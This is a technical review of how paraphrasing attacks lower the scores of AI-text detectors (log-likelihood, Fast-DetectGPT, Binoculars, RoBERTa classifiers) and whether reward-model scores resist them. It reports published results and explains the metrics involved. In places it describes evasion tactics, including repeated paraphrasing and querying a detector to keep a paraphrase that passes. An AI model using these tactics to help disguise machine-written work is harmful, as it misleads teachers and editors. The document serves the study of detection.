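# Paraphrasing attacks on detectors of AI-written text, and whether reward scores withstand them

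## Detectors, paraphrases and reward models

A detector of AI-written text is a program that computes a score from a text and classifies the text as machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Teachers use detectors on homework, and editors use them on manuscripts. The easiest way to evade a detector is a paraphrasing attack, in which someone has a second program reword a machine-written text without changing its meaning, then submits the reworded version. The new wording gets a new score, which may fall on the human side of the threshold.

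Researchers have therefore looked for a score that rewording would not change. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, proposed using the output of a reward model, a model trained to estimate how much people would like a text. People should like a good answer about as much after a few words are swapped, so its score should stay about the same. To judge that argument, readers need to know how detectors use scores, what counts as a paraphrase, and what a reward model's score means.

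### A score and a threshold

A zero-shot detector scores a text using the word probabilities of an existing language model. Given the beginning of a text, such a model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The detector runs the whole text through the model and combines the probabilities of the words that did come next into one number. In the simplest version, this is the average log probability, and a high average counts as a sign of machine writing because language models mostly pick words that language models rate as likely. The method is called "zero-shot" because building the score requires no labelled examples. Binoculars, a current detector of this kind, is among those that Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) examined in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*. Zero-shot detectors have a practical weakness even when nobody attacks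 them. As Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, and a teacher checking an essay rarely knows which model that was.

A trained detector is instead a classifier fitted to texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. Developers usually start from RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that is good at classifying text; OpenAI fine-tuned it in this way on the output of its own GPT-2. The classifier can pick up any regularity that distinguishes the two kinds of text, including ones its developers never thought of. It can also pick up habits peculiar to the models that produced its training texts, which is why Sadasivan and colleagues argue that a trained detector needs retraining for each newly released language model.

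Both kinds of detector need a threshold, and setting it requires running the detector on texts known to be written by people. Even a zero-shot detector therefore needs some human writing, but only for this purpose.

Watermarking and retrieval both depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the language model. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words, and retrieval means searching a company's log of everything its model has produced. Zero-shot detectors, trained detectors and reward scores use only the text itself.

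### Two ways to grade a detector

The table shows invented detector scores for ten texts, five written by people and five by a machine. A higher score means the detector treats the text as more machine-like. The last row gives the scores of the same five machine texts after paraphrasing, which lowered each score by 2.5 points.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
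| Machine texts | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Machine texts, reworded | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. Five machine texts and five human texts make 25 pairs. The machine texts with scores of 9, 8 and 7 each score higher than all five human texts, the one with 5 scores higher than four of them, and the one with 3 scores higher than three. The machine text therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%. (A tie would count as half.) After rewording, the count falls to 17 and the AUROC to 68%. A detector that guesses gets 50%. Below 50%, human texts usually score as more machine-like than machine texts do.

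That calculation uses no threshold, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing detectors but is also its flaw. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of the same measure in medical testing, also describes AUROC as the average hit rate over all possible false-alarm rates. Most of those rates are too high for any school to accept, yet a threshold that flags 40% of honest students contributes as much to the average as one that flags almost nobody.

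The hit rate at 1% false positives deals with this by fixing the false alarm rate first. It is the share of machine texts the detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags one human text in a hundred. The example has only five human texts, so the closest equivalent is a threshold just above 6, which flags none of them. That threshold catches three of the five machine texts, or 60%. The human texts are not reworded, so the threshold stays the same, and after the machine texts are reworded it catches one of them, or 20%.

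The two measures can also diverge without an attack. If the human text that scored 6 had instead scored 10, because its author writes in the style of a manual, AUROC on the original machine texts would fall from 88% to 76%. The hit rate would fall from 60% to zero, since no machine text scores above 10.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, recommend measuring detection at a fixed low false positive rate rather than by AUROC, and add that "even 1% is likely too high in practice". At that rate, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would falsely accuse about a hundred students. But the stricter measure is noisier. In a test with 150 human texts, 1% is 1.5 texts, so the result depends on how the detector scores one or two unusual writers.

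### Who rewords, and why

Krishna and colleagues define a paraphrase attack as the rewriting of AI-generated text by another, usually smaller, model, so that it conveys approximately the same meaning in different words and syntax. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the content stays the same and the surface changes. According to Sadasivan and colleagues, an attacker might paraphrase rather than write the text with an undetectable model from the start because the best model for the job may well be a detectable one. The attacker can then use the stronger model to produce the content and a weaker one to disguise it.

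Their list of likely attackers includes plagiarists, spammers, and people who produce fake news and fake product reviews. How well the paraphrased text must read depends on its use. For example, a propagandist can tolerate clumsier prose in a social media post than in a news article.

Students can use "humanisers", programs that reword AI text so that it reads like a person's (Constantin, 2026, *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*). Advice on them spreads through TikTok and YouTube (이, 2026, *AI로 과제해도 걸릴 일 없다?*). Scientists use them too, and some don't see this as an attack. *“人性化”工具可消除AI生成文本的痕迹，引发科学家警惕* (李, 2026) reports on a humaniser that Jie Ding of the University of Minnesota made for papers and grant applications. Misha Teplitskiy, who studies science policy, defends such tools because they reduce the disadvantage for researchers whose first language is not English.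 The plant biologist Miguel Angel Blazquez Rodriguez calls using them cheating. The same rewording produces the same detector score whatever the writer's motive.

The strength of a paraphrasing attack depends partly on whether the attacker can query the detector. In the basic attack, which Krishna and colleagues use, the attacker makes one paraphrase without checking whether it passes. An attacker who can query the detector may instead make twenty paraphrases, score them all, and keep one that passes. A detector that withstands the basic attack may still fail against this much stronger one.

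### How studies do the rewording

The simplest paraphrasers work sentence by sentence. T5 is a family of Google models that turn one piece of text into another, and developers have fine-tuned small versions of it on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Sadasivan and colleagues use one with 222 million parameters. The program splits a passage into sentences, rewords each without using the others as context, and joins the results, so the order of the sentences and the breaks between them stay the same.

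DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that Krishna and colleagues built, paraphrases whole paragraphs. They trained it on foreign novels that had two English translations, in which corresponding paragraphs have nearly the same content in different words. The researchers matched up the sentences of these paragraphs, took a run of sentences from one version, shuffled them, and trained the model to produce the matching run from the other version. Each of the 6.3 million examples also included two numbers, one for lexical diversity and one for reordering. They calculated lexical diversity from the share of words that the two versions have in common, and reordering from how much the order of those shared words differs. Users of the trained model can set each number from 0 to 100. At a lexical setting of 20, or "L20", roughly a fifth of the words change. The attacks in the paper use L20, L40 and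 L60, with reordering set to 0 or 60. DIPPER also reads the text around the passage, including the prompt, and can merge or split sentences.

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote a system prompt that turns Llama 2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, into a paraphraser. This method is probably the closest to what ordinary users do. It has no setting for the amount of change, which depends on the prompt and the model's habits. Developers train chat models to write text that people like, so a paraphrase may get a high reward score because a chat model wrote it, however much the original wording changed.

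Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back. Like DIPPER's training data, it relies on translation keeping the meaning roughly fixed while the wording varies. Tests of detectors also use translation in other ways. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten texts, cites an evaluation of detection tools on machine-translated writing and a dataset of ChatGPT's answers in translated, summarised and paraphrased form. Summaries are paraphrases only in a loose sense, because they leave things out.

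Any of these methods can be applied repeatedly (or "recursively"), with the output of one round becoming the input of the next. Each round moves the wording further from the original but may also change the meaning. Krishna and colleagues chose not to repeat paraphrasing because they expected too much drift. Sadasivan and colleagues used up to five rounds and had people rate the paraphrases from every round for content and grammar.

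### What counts as a paraphrase

A paraphrase must keep the meaning of the original, and Krishna and colleagues checked this in two ways. They used a similarity model to compare each paraphrase with its original, and counted the meaning as preserved if the score was above 0.76, the average for two human translations of the same paragraph. (Random pairs of paragraphs from the same book average 0.09.) They also asked three English teachers and editors to grade a sample on a scale from 1 (not even on the same topic) to 5 ("approximately equivalent"). A grade of 4 allows for minor factual errors.

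Their own sample item, a passage about the warship HMS *New Zealand*, shows how small such a slip can be. The original attributes "most of the other damage" to shrapnel and splinters, meaning the damage apart from one heavy shell and two disabled guns. The paraphrase drops "other" and says "the majority of the damage", so the claim is now about all of the damage. A reader would hardly notice the change, but a careful judge of quality might, which matters for a reward model because its purpose is to judge quality.

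The amount of rewording matters as much as the meaning. Take this sentence:

*The committee rejected the proposal because it would have cost too much.*

A synonym swap changes one word in twelve:

*The committee rejected the plan because it would have cost too much.*

A full rewrite keeps the meaning and almost nothing else:

*On grounds of expense, the panel turned the plan down.*

Word overlap is twice the number of words a version shares with the original, divided by the total number of words in the two sentences. DIPPER's lexical setting is based on this kind of overlap. The swap has an overlap of 22/24, or 92%. The rewrite shares only the two instances of "the", so its overlap is 4/22, or 18%. A study could report either paraphrase as "rewording", but only the swap is a small change, so an argument that begins with "when a few words change" applies to the swap and not to the rewrite.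 Even L20, the mildest setting in the DIPPER attacks, changes more than twice the share of words that the swap does.

Typos are one of three other ways of altering or replacing a text that are easy to confuse with paraphrasing. Students also use "autotypers", which, according to 이's report, deliberately enter text slowly or mix in spelling mistakes. A typo damages a word but leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, while a good paraphrase rewords the sentence and has no more errors than its source. Typos might well change a reward score when a good paraphrase would not.

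In a paraphrasing attack, the correct verdict is clear because a machine wrote the original text as well as rewording it. It is less clear when a machine polishes a draft that a person wrote. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) says lightly AI-edited text can be classed as AI text or as human text with assistance, and treats the error rates under the two readings as not comparable. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* treats human-AI collaboration as a separate category.

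Comparing two answers that a chat model gives to the same question does not test whether wording alone changes a score. The answers will overlap in content, but one may include a fact or an argument that the other lacks, and that may be why their scores differ.

### How a reward model gets its numbers

People who grade answers from 1 to 10 use the scale differently, so one person may give a 7 where another gives a 5. Asking them which of two answers is better avoids most of this problem. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives this as the reason comparisons are so common, and notes that AI systems increasingly make the choice in place of people.

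*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the method for training reward models that later work follows. About 40 contractors produced the data. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which yielded six pairwise comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data suited a formula that predicts the probability of a choice rather than a certain winner.

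To build the reward model, the team took a language model, removed the last layer, which turns its internal state into word probabilities, and had it output a single number instead. The input is a prompt together with a response. The number is the reward, *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, then links the rewards of two responses A and B to the chance that a person prefers A:

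$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, of being picked. That probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 88% when the difference is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Training on the comparisons adjusts the model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. If a contractor picked B in this example, which had a probability of only 27%, the adjustment raises B's reward and lowers A's. If the contractor picked A, a smaller adjustment moves the rewards further apart.

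*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two main uses for the finished reward model. The first is the training method named in the title. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps it from straying too far from where it started. The second is best-of-N selection, where the language model writes several responses to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Developers still train reward models with the same formula. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one that its developers trained on human comparisons, starting from a language model with 72 billion parameters.

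None of this has anything to do with catching cheats. The link is that chat models come out of training with a push towards high rewards, so their texts may score higher than what people write. A reward model that someone uses as a detector just as it is, with no further training for the purpose, is a base reward model. (A related quantity, the implicit reward, needs no separate reward model: it compares a text's probability under an instruction-tuned model with its probability under the base model that the tuned one came from.)

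A detector that uses the reward as its score relies on the reward's absolute value, which training does not determine. The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns that the absolute value has no probabilistic meaning. The InstructGPT team had to set the zero point by hand, shifting all rewards until the contractors' own sample answers averaged 0. The comparisons are also always between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 5 points to every answer about gardening and none to answers about tax law and still fit the data equally well. A detector with one threshold for all topics relies on this not happening on a large scale, but the formula does not prevent it.

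The formula is more helpful for paraphrases because an original and its paraphrase answer the same prompt. The score shift, which is the paraphrase's reward minus the original's, is therefore the kind of difference that the reward model's training targeted. A shift of −1 means the model predicts that 27% of people would choose the paraphrase over the original, and a shift of zero means it predicts an even split.

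## How paraphrasing lowers scores built on word probabilities

The best-known zero-shot scores are all calculated from the probabilities that a language model (the scoring model) gives to a text's tokens (words or pieces of words). The scores differ in what they compare these probabilities with, so the same paraphrase can change two scores by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions.

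### Log-likelihood and log-rank

The simplest score is the mean log probability, which researchers call the log-likelihood. For a text *x* of *n* tokens it is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of the token at position *i* given everything before it. The logarithm is the natural one, so a probability of 22% gives about −1.5 and a probability of 0.25% gives about −6.0. A value nearer zero means more predictable text.

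Suppose a machine text of 100 tokens has a mean log probability of −2.0 per token, and human texts on the same subject have means near −2.6. A paraphraser replaces ten tokens that each had a log probability of −1.5 with synonyms that each have −6.0. The total falls by 10 × 4.5 = 45, so the mean falls by 0.45, to −2.45. Changing a tenth of the tokens has closed three quarters of the gap between machine and human text. Log probabilities cannot rise above zero but can fall far below it, so a few unlikely words outweigh many likely ones. In a real text, each new word also changes the probabilities of the words after it, because it becomes part of their context.

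Log-rank uses a token's place in the scoring model's list of candidates, where the likeliest candidate has rank 1:

$$R(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log r(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Because of the minus sign, higher scores indicate more machine-like text. If the ten replacements in the example each have rank 60 and the original words each had rank 2, the log rank at those positions rises from 0.7 to 4.1 and the score falls by 0.34. Ranks don't measure how confident the scoring model was, but an improbable synonym is usually also far down the model's ranking, so paraphrasing tends to lower both log-rank and log-likelihood scores.

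### DetectGPT

Both of these scores depend heavily on the subject. An article about an obscure enzyme is full of unlikely words whoever wrote it. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, allows for this by comparing a text with altered copies of itself. A T5 model blanks out short stretches of the text and fills them in again, many times over, and the score is

$$D(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_j)}{\sigma}$$

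where $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_k$ are the altered copies, $\log p$ is the total log probability of a whole text, and σ is the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wrote This?*, describe the idea behind it: machine text tends to sit at a local peak of the model's log probability, so small changes lower it, while the same changes to human text may lower or raise it. Researchers call this property curvature.

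A paraphrase moves the text off the peak in log probability. Say the original has a total log probability of −200 and its altered copies average −215, a difference of 15. The paraphrase has a total of −245. When the T5 model alters the paraphrase, some edits replace its unlikely synonyms with likelier words, so the new copies average perhaps −250 and the difference shrinks to 5. The weakness is built into the method, because the altered copies are themselves light rewordings by a machine. If small rewordings lower the log probability of machine text, as the method assumes, a paraphrase should lower it too.

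### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

DetectGPT is slow because the scoring model has to read every copy. Fast-DetectGPT instead considers, at each position, which other tokens could have come next, and leaves the rest of the text alone. Wu and colleagues give the gain in speed as 340-fold. The score is

$$F(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v}q(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i})$$

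Here *v* runs over the whole vocabulary, and *q* is the model that proposes the alternatives, which may be the scoring model itself. The average μ is the total log probability expected if *q* had picked every token, and σ is the standard deviation around it. The program can estimate μ by sampling from *q* or compute it exactly, as in the formula.

In the running example, if μ is −260 and σ is 17, the machine text scores (−200 + 260)/17 = 3.5, a human text with a total of −260 scores 0, and the paraphrase scores 0.9. Paraphrasing again removes about three quarters of the gap between the machine and human texts.

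Binoculars takes a ratio and uses two related models. Shportko and Verbitsky ran it with Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two models' probabilities, the score is

$$B(x)=\frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log p_1(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{v}p_1(v\mid x_{<i})\log p_2(v\mid x_{<i})}$$

The ratio's numerator measures how unlikely the actual words are. The denominator, the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other model, and it rises when the subject or the prompt makes the next word hard to guess. The method classifies text with a low ratio as machine-written. Shportko and Verbitsky found a median ratio of about 1.0 for human text and used the method's published threshold of 0.901.

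If the Binoculars denominator is 2.6 in the example, the machine text scores 2.0/2.6 = 0.77, the human text scores 1.0, and the paraphrase scores 2.45/2.6 = 0.94, which is above the threshold and passes as human. But if the odd synonyms also make the following words harder to predict and raise the denominator to 2.75, the paraphrase scores 0.89 and Binoculars still classifies it as machine text. Fast-DetectGPT has the same partial protection because μ changes with the context, but log-likelihood and log-rank have no such protection.

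### The DIPPER attack of 2023

Krishna and colleagues measured the effect on texts from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-13B (13 billion) and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. Each model continued two-sentence openings from Wikipedia for 300 tokens and, in a separate task, wrote long answers to questions. The researchers then used DIPPER to reword each text once, three sentences at a time, and cut the original, the paraphrase and the matching human text to the same number of words. They set the detection threshold so that 1% of the human texts would be wrongly flagged as AI-written.

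The table gives DetectGPT's hit rate in percent. "L" is the lexical setting, and the last row adds reordering at a setting of 60.

| Rewording | GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | GPT-2 XL, answers | OPT-13B, Wikipedia | OPT-13B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 74.9 | 14.3 | 29.8 |
| L20 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| L40 | 15.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| L60 | 8.7 | 15.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| L60 and reordering | 4.6 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

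The often-quoted fall from 70.3% to 4.6% comes from the strongest paraphrasing setting. On the Wikipedia texts, the mildest setting, L20, accounts for 42 of those 66 points. Adding sentence reordering at L60 roughly halves the remaining detection rate. At the strongest setting, 94% of the GPT-2 XL paraphrases still passed the similarity test for keeping the meaning.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because it depends on a model from 2019. DetectGPT missed 86% of OPT-13B's Wikipedia texts even before paraphrasing. It detected none of the GPT-3.5 texts for the same task at a 1% false positive rate, so the researchers raised the rate to 20%. It then detected only 26.5% of the original texts, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. The strongest paraphrasing lowered the detection rate to 4.5%.

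### Two tests with a T5 paraphraser

Later tests with a T5 paraphraser differ on how much it hurts detection. Wu and colleagues report that eight zero-shot methods lost 12.93 AUROC points on average. Revise-Detect, which has ChatGPT revise the text and measures how much it changes, lost almost nothing, while the other seven lost about 14.6 points on average. The paper's own detector, GECScore, compares a text with a grammar-corrected version of itself, on the theory that people make more mistakes than machines. It fell from 98.0% to 87.7% on news articles and from 99.2% to 88.3% on stories.

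Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, found much smaller losses for Fast-DetectGPT: 1.5 points on news by Llama-3-8B, 2.7 on stories by GPT-NeoX-20B, and 2.1 on encyclopedia-style passages by Llama-2-13B. The last figure is doubtful because the paraphrasing test lists starting scores of 94.85% for Fast-DetectGPT and 97.32% for another detector, Lastde++, on those passages, while the paper's main results list them the other way round. If the paraphrasing test has them swapped, Fast-DetectGPT lost at least 4.5 points. Chen and Khisti's own detector, SurpMark, lost less than 0.7 points on every set when they reworded only the texts under test. It sorts tokens into levels of surprise and looks at how a text moves between levels, since language models tend to follow a surprising token with a very predictable one.

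Both teams used a T5 paraphraser, so the paraphraser is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. The generators differ far more. Broken down by generator, Wu and colleagues' own results for Fast-DetectGPT contain both small and large losses:

| AUROC, original → reworded | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 97.6 → 91.8 | 99.9 → 97.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 80.8 → 65.7 | 99.4 → 93.8 |
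| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 47.9 | 99.6 → 92.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.9 → 69.1 | 97.6 → 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.5 → 43.8 | 99.3 → 80.3 |

Paraphrasing lowered Fast-DetectGPT's results on Llama-3 text by 5.8 and 2.1 points, close to the drops Chen and Khisti found with open models, two of them from the Llama family. The drops on GPT-4o text were 32.7 and 19.1 points, so the Llama-3 results alone would make the detector look more robust than it is.

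Part of this contrast comes from AUROC itself. Define the separation *d* as the distance between the mean scores of machine and human texts, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad \text{hit rate at 1\% false positives}=\Phi(d-2.33)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The two measures respond very differently to the same loss:

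| Separation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98% | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Hit rate at 1% false positives | 75% | 37% | 9% | 1% |

A paraphraser that lowers every machine text's score by one standard deviation reduces AUROC by 6 points if the separation between human and machine scores starts at 3 standard deviations, and by 26 points if it starts at 1. Under this model, paraphrasing reduced the separation from 2.8 to 2.0 for the Llama-3 news texts and from 1.0 to −0.2 for the GPT-4o news texts. GPT-4o's AUROC loss is more than five times as large as Llama-3's, but its loss of separation is only one and a half times as large. Most of the difference arises because GPT-4o's news texts scored close to human writing before paraphrasing.

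The same formulas put the DIPPER result on a common scale with the T5 results. A fall in hit rate from 70.3% to 4.6% corresponds to a fall in AUROC from about 98% to about 67%. In the other direction, Chen and Khisti's loss of 1.5 AUROC points on Llama-3-8B news corresponds to a hit rate that falls from about 61% to about 52%, which a school would notice. (Their test sets had 150 human and 150 machine texts, so an AUROC near 97% has a standard error of about one point, and a loss of 1.5 points is hard to tell from noise.)

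The two papers' results still differ by about four points on Llama-3 news, so the generator and metric do not explain the whole gap. The papers also used different sizes of Llama-3, text lengths (at least 300 words against 100 to 200 tokens) and scoring models (GPT-Neo-2.7B against GPT-2 Large). Neither paper varies these factors one at a time under paraphrasing.

### Rewording can raise a score

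In the invented example, the new words were less likely than the old ones. The same is true when a program swaps in synonyms from a list. A paraphraser, however, is a language model and chooses words to which it assigns high probability. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested both kinds of rewording on texts from RAID, a public collection that covers eleven generators. All figures are percentages, and Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-Neo-2.7B as its scoring model.

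| Score | AUROC: original | Synonyms | DIPPER | Hit rate at 1%: original | Synonyms | DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 75.2 | 51.4 | 69.3 | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Log-rank | 77.1 | 53.5 | 70.8 | 23 | 9 | 7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 82.8 | 58.3 | 91.3 | 69 | 22 | 59 |
| Binoculars | 85.4 | 67.3 | 93.5 | 74 | 30 | 68 |

The synonym program replaced about a fifth of the words and lowered the scores, as the example predicts. On average, the log-likelihood score fell by 93% of the original gap between machine and human texts, the Fast-DetectGPT score by 101% and the Binoculars score by 74%. (Shill and Nandi set the sign of every score so that higher means more machine-like.) *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports a similar result for synonym swaps, with Binoculars missing 70% of the machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT missing 73%.

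DIPPER raised the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars while lowering their hit rates. Shill and Nandi attribute this to DIPPER leaving its own signature on a text and making the scores of machine texts more uniform. When they ran human texts through it, the share flagged rose from 1% to 14% for Binoculars and from 1% to 20% for Fast-DetectGPT. DIPPER therefore seems to pull scores towards a range of its own. Some machine texts start below that range. On texts sampled from MPT, an older open model, Binoculars had an AUROC of only 43%, so it tended to score them as less machine-like than human writing. Raising such low scores improves AUROC. Very high scores come down, and some drop below the strict threshold, which reduces the hit rate. Such a mixture also does not fit the bell-curve model, under which an AUROC of 85% could not occur with a hit rate of 74%.

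Log-likelihood and log-rank fell on both measures. This fits the difference between the formulas, because DIPPER's wording can be improbable in absolute terms and still be no less probable than what a model would typically generate in the same context.

Some paraphrasers lower Fast-DetectGPT's scores much more than this. Shill and Nandi also tested a defence in which the detector paraphrases each incoming text five times and scores the results. The average score of machine texts fell from 4.56 to −0.50, slightly below the −0.24 of unparaphrased human texts. This rewording must have lowered scores much more than the DIPPER attack did, since Fast-DetectGPT separated the DIPPER versions of the same machine texts from human writing with an AUROC of 96%.

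The type of paraphraser matters in other tests too. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a benchmark in eight languages, uses F1, a measure that combines the hit rate with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. Log-likelihood averaged an F1 of 33 out of 100 on texts reworded by decoder models, the design behind chat models, and 21 on texts reworded by sequence-to-sequence models, the family that includes T5. Shill and Nandi contrast a single pass of DIPPER with programs built for evasion, which still defeat detectors. Binoculars' F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.55 when Shportko and Verbitsky put 201 machine texts through GPTinf, a commercial humaniser. They calculated the lower figure on a separate set of 402 texts, half of them human, so the change of test set may explain some of the fall.

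### Scoring models and newer generators

*Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) reports more recent measurements, which fall between those from the two T5 tests. Across six comparisons, paraphrasing lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by 4.9 to 13.4 points. In one of them, log-rank fell from 97.2% to 76.5%, Fast-DetectGPT from 98.3% to 88.6%, and Binoculars from 98.8% to 89.4%. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which allow for the context, thus lost about half as much as log-rank, which does not. This advantage was not consistent in Wu and colleagues' test, where Fast-DetectGPT lost less than log-likelihood on stories but more on news.

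The choice of scoring model can matter as much as the attack. Wu and colleagues report an AUROC of 76.5% for Fast-DetectGPT on unattacked GPT-4o news. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running many detectors under one set-up, gives 92.4% for the same detector, generator and source of news articles. Chen and Khisti tested the effect directly on news written by Llama-3.2-3B. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 61.9% with GPT-2 Large as the scoring model and 90.5% with Llama-3.2-3B scoring its own output.

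A small, old scoring model can barely detect text by stronger chat models, so paraphrasing can hardly reduce its performance further. Chen and Khisti tested detection on unparaphrased texts by GPT-5-Chat, a model from 2025. On news, Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 Large had an AUROC of 48.5% and a hit rate of 2% at 1% false positives, which is about as good as guessing. On stories the AUROC was 30%, so the detector usually rated GPT-5-Chat's fiction as more human than the human fiction. Replacing GPT-2 Large with Qwen-3-32B, a much larger and newer model, raised the AUROC to 84.9% on news and 69.9% on stories. Scale alone does not explain the improvement, because a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached only 49.1% on news, while a Qwen model of the same size reached 77.9%. A paraphrasing test on such texts would therefore need a scoring model that can detect the originals, because otherwise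 a small loss would not be evidence of robustness.

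## How paraphrasing affects trained classifiers, and the limit on any detector

A trained detector has no short formula like those for log-likelihood or Binoculars, so nobody can work out by hand how a paraphrase will change its score. The score depends on whatever features distinguished the machine texts in its training data from the human ones. These are often habits of the particular models that wrote the machine texts, such as stock phrases or ways of ending a paragraph.

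A paraphraser replaces those habits with its own. If the training set contained no similar paraphrased texts, the score can fall or rise, depending on whether the new wording resembles the human or the machine-written training texts.

### RAID

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared trained and zero-shot detectors on the same texts. They collected roughly 2,000 human documents from each of eight genres, including news, recipes and poetry, and had eleven language models write a counterpart to each one from its title. Varying the sampling settings and applying eleven kinds of attack brought the collection to more than six million texts. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so the results are out of date, but few tests have covered so many detectors under the same conditions.

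The team set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human texts. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, trained only on GPT-2's output, caught 99.6% of GPT-2's news articles, 69.4% of ChatGPT's and 41.5% of GPT-4's.

For the paraphrasing attack, the team ran each text through DIPPER once. For the synonym attack, they swapped in words suggested by BERT, a language model from 2018. The table gives hit rates in percent at a false positive rate of 5%. GPTZero and Originality are commercial products, and GLTR is a zero-shot method based on token ranks.

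| Detector | Type | Original | DIPPER | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (GPT-2) | Trained | 56.7 | 72.9 | 79.4 |
| RADAR | Trained | 70.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 66.5 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Originality | Commercial | 85.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| GLTR | Zero-shot | 62.6 | 47.2 | 31.2 |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 79.6 | 80.3 | 43.5 |

The synonym swaps nearly halved Binoculars' hit rate but raised the RoBERTa detector's by 23 points. Dugan and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-2, RoBERTa, BERT and T5 (the model underlying DIPPER) come from the same few years and learned from similar data. If they are right, rewording a text by Mistral or GPT-4 with one of these models makes it more like the GPT-2 texts that the detector learned to flag.

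That gain would not last against a newer paraphraser. It may also come with false alarms, since DIPPER would give a person's own draft the same 2019-era style. Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars flagged far more human texts after DIPPER had reworded them.

### The same detector with a T5 paraphraser

Sadasivan and colleagues tested OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors with the small T5 paraphraser that works sentence by sentence. These are hit rates in percent at 1% false positives:

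| Machine texts | RoBERTa-Large: original | Reworded | RoBERTa-Base: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 100 | 92.5 | 88.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-2, medical | 90.2 | 60.6 | 74.8 | 18.1 |
| OPT-1.3B, news | 95.6 | 47.9 | 69.4 | 2.5 |

The larger detector held up well on GPT-2's news articles but lost half its detections on news by OPT-1.3B, a model whose output it was not trained on. The AUROC on the OPT texts fell only from 99.8% to 94.5%. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, both drops reflect the same fall in separation, from about 4.0 standard deviations to about 2.3.

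An attacker who could query the detector and choose from five paraphrases of each OPT article reduced the larger detector's hit rate further, to 24.4%.

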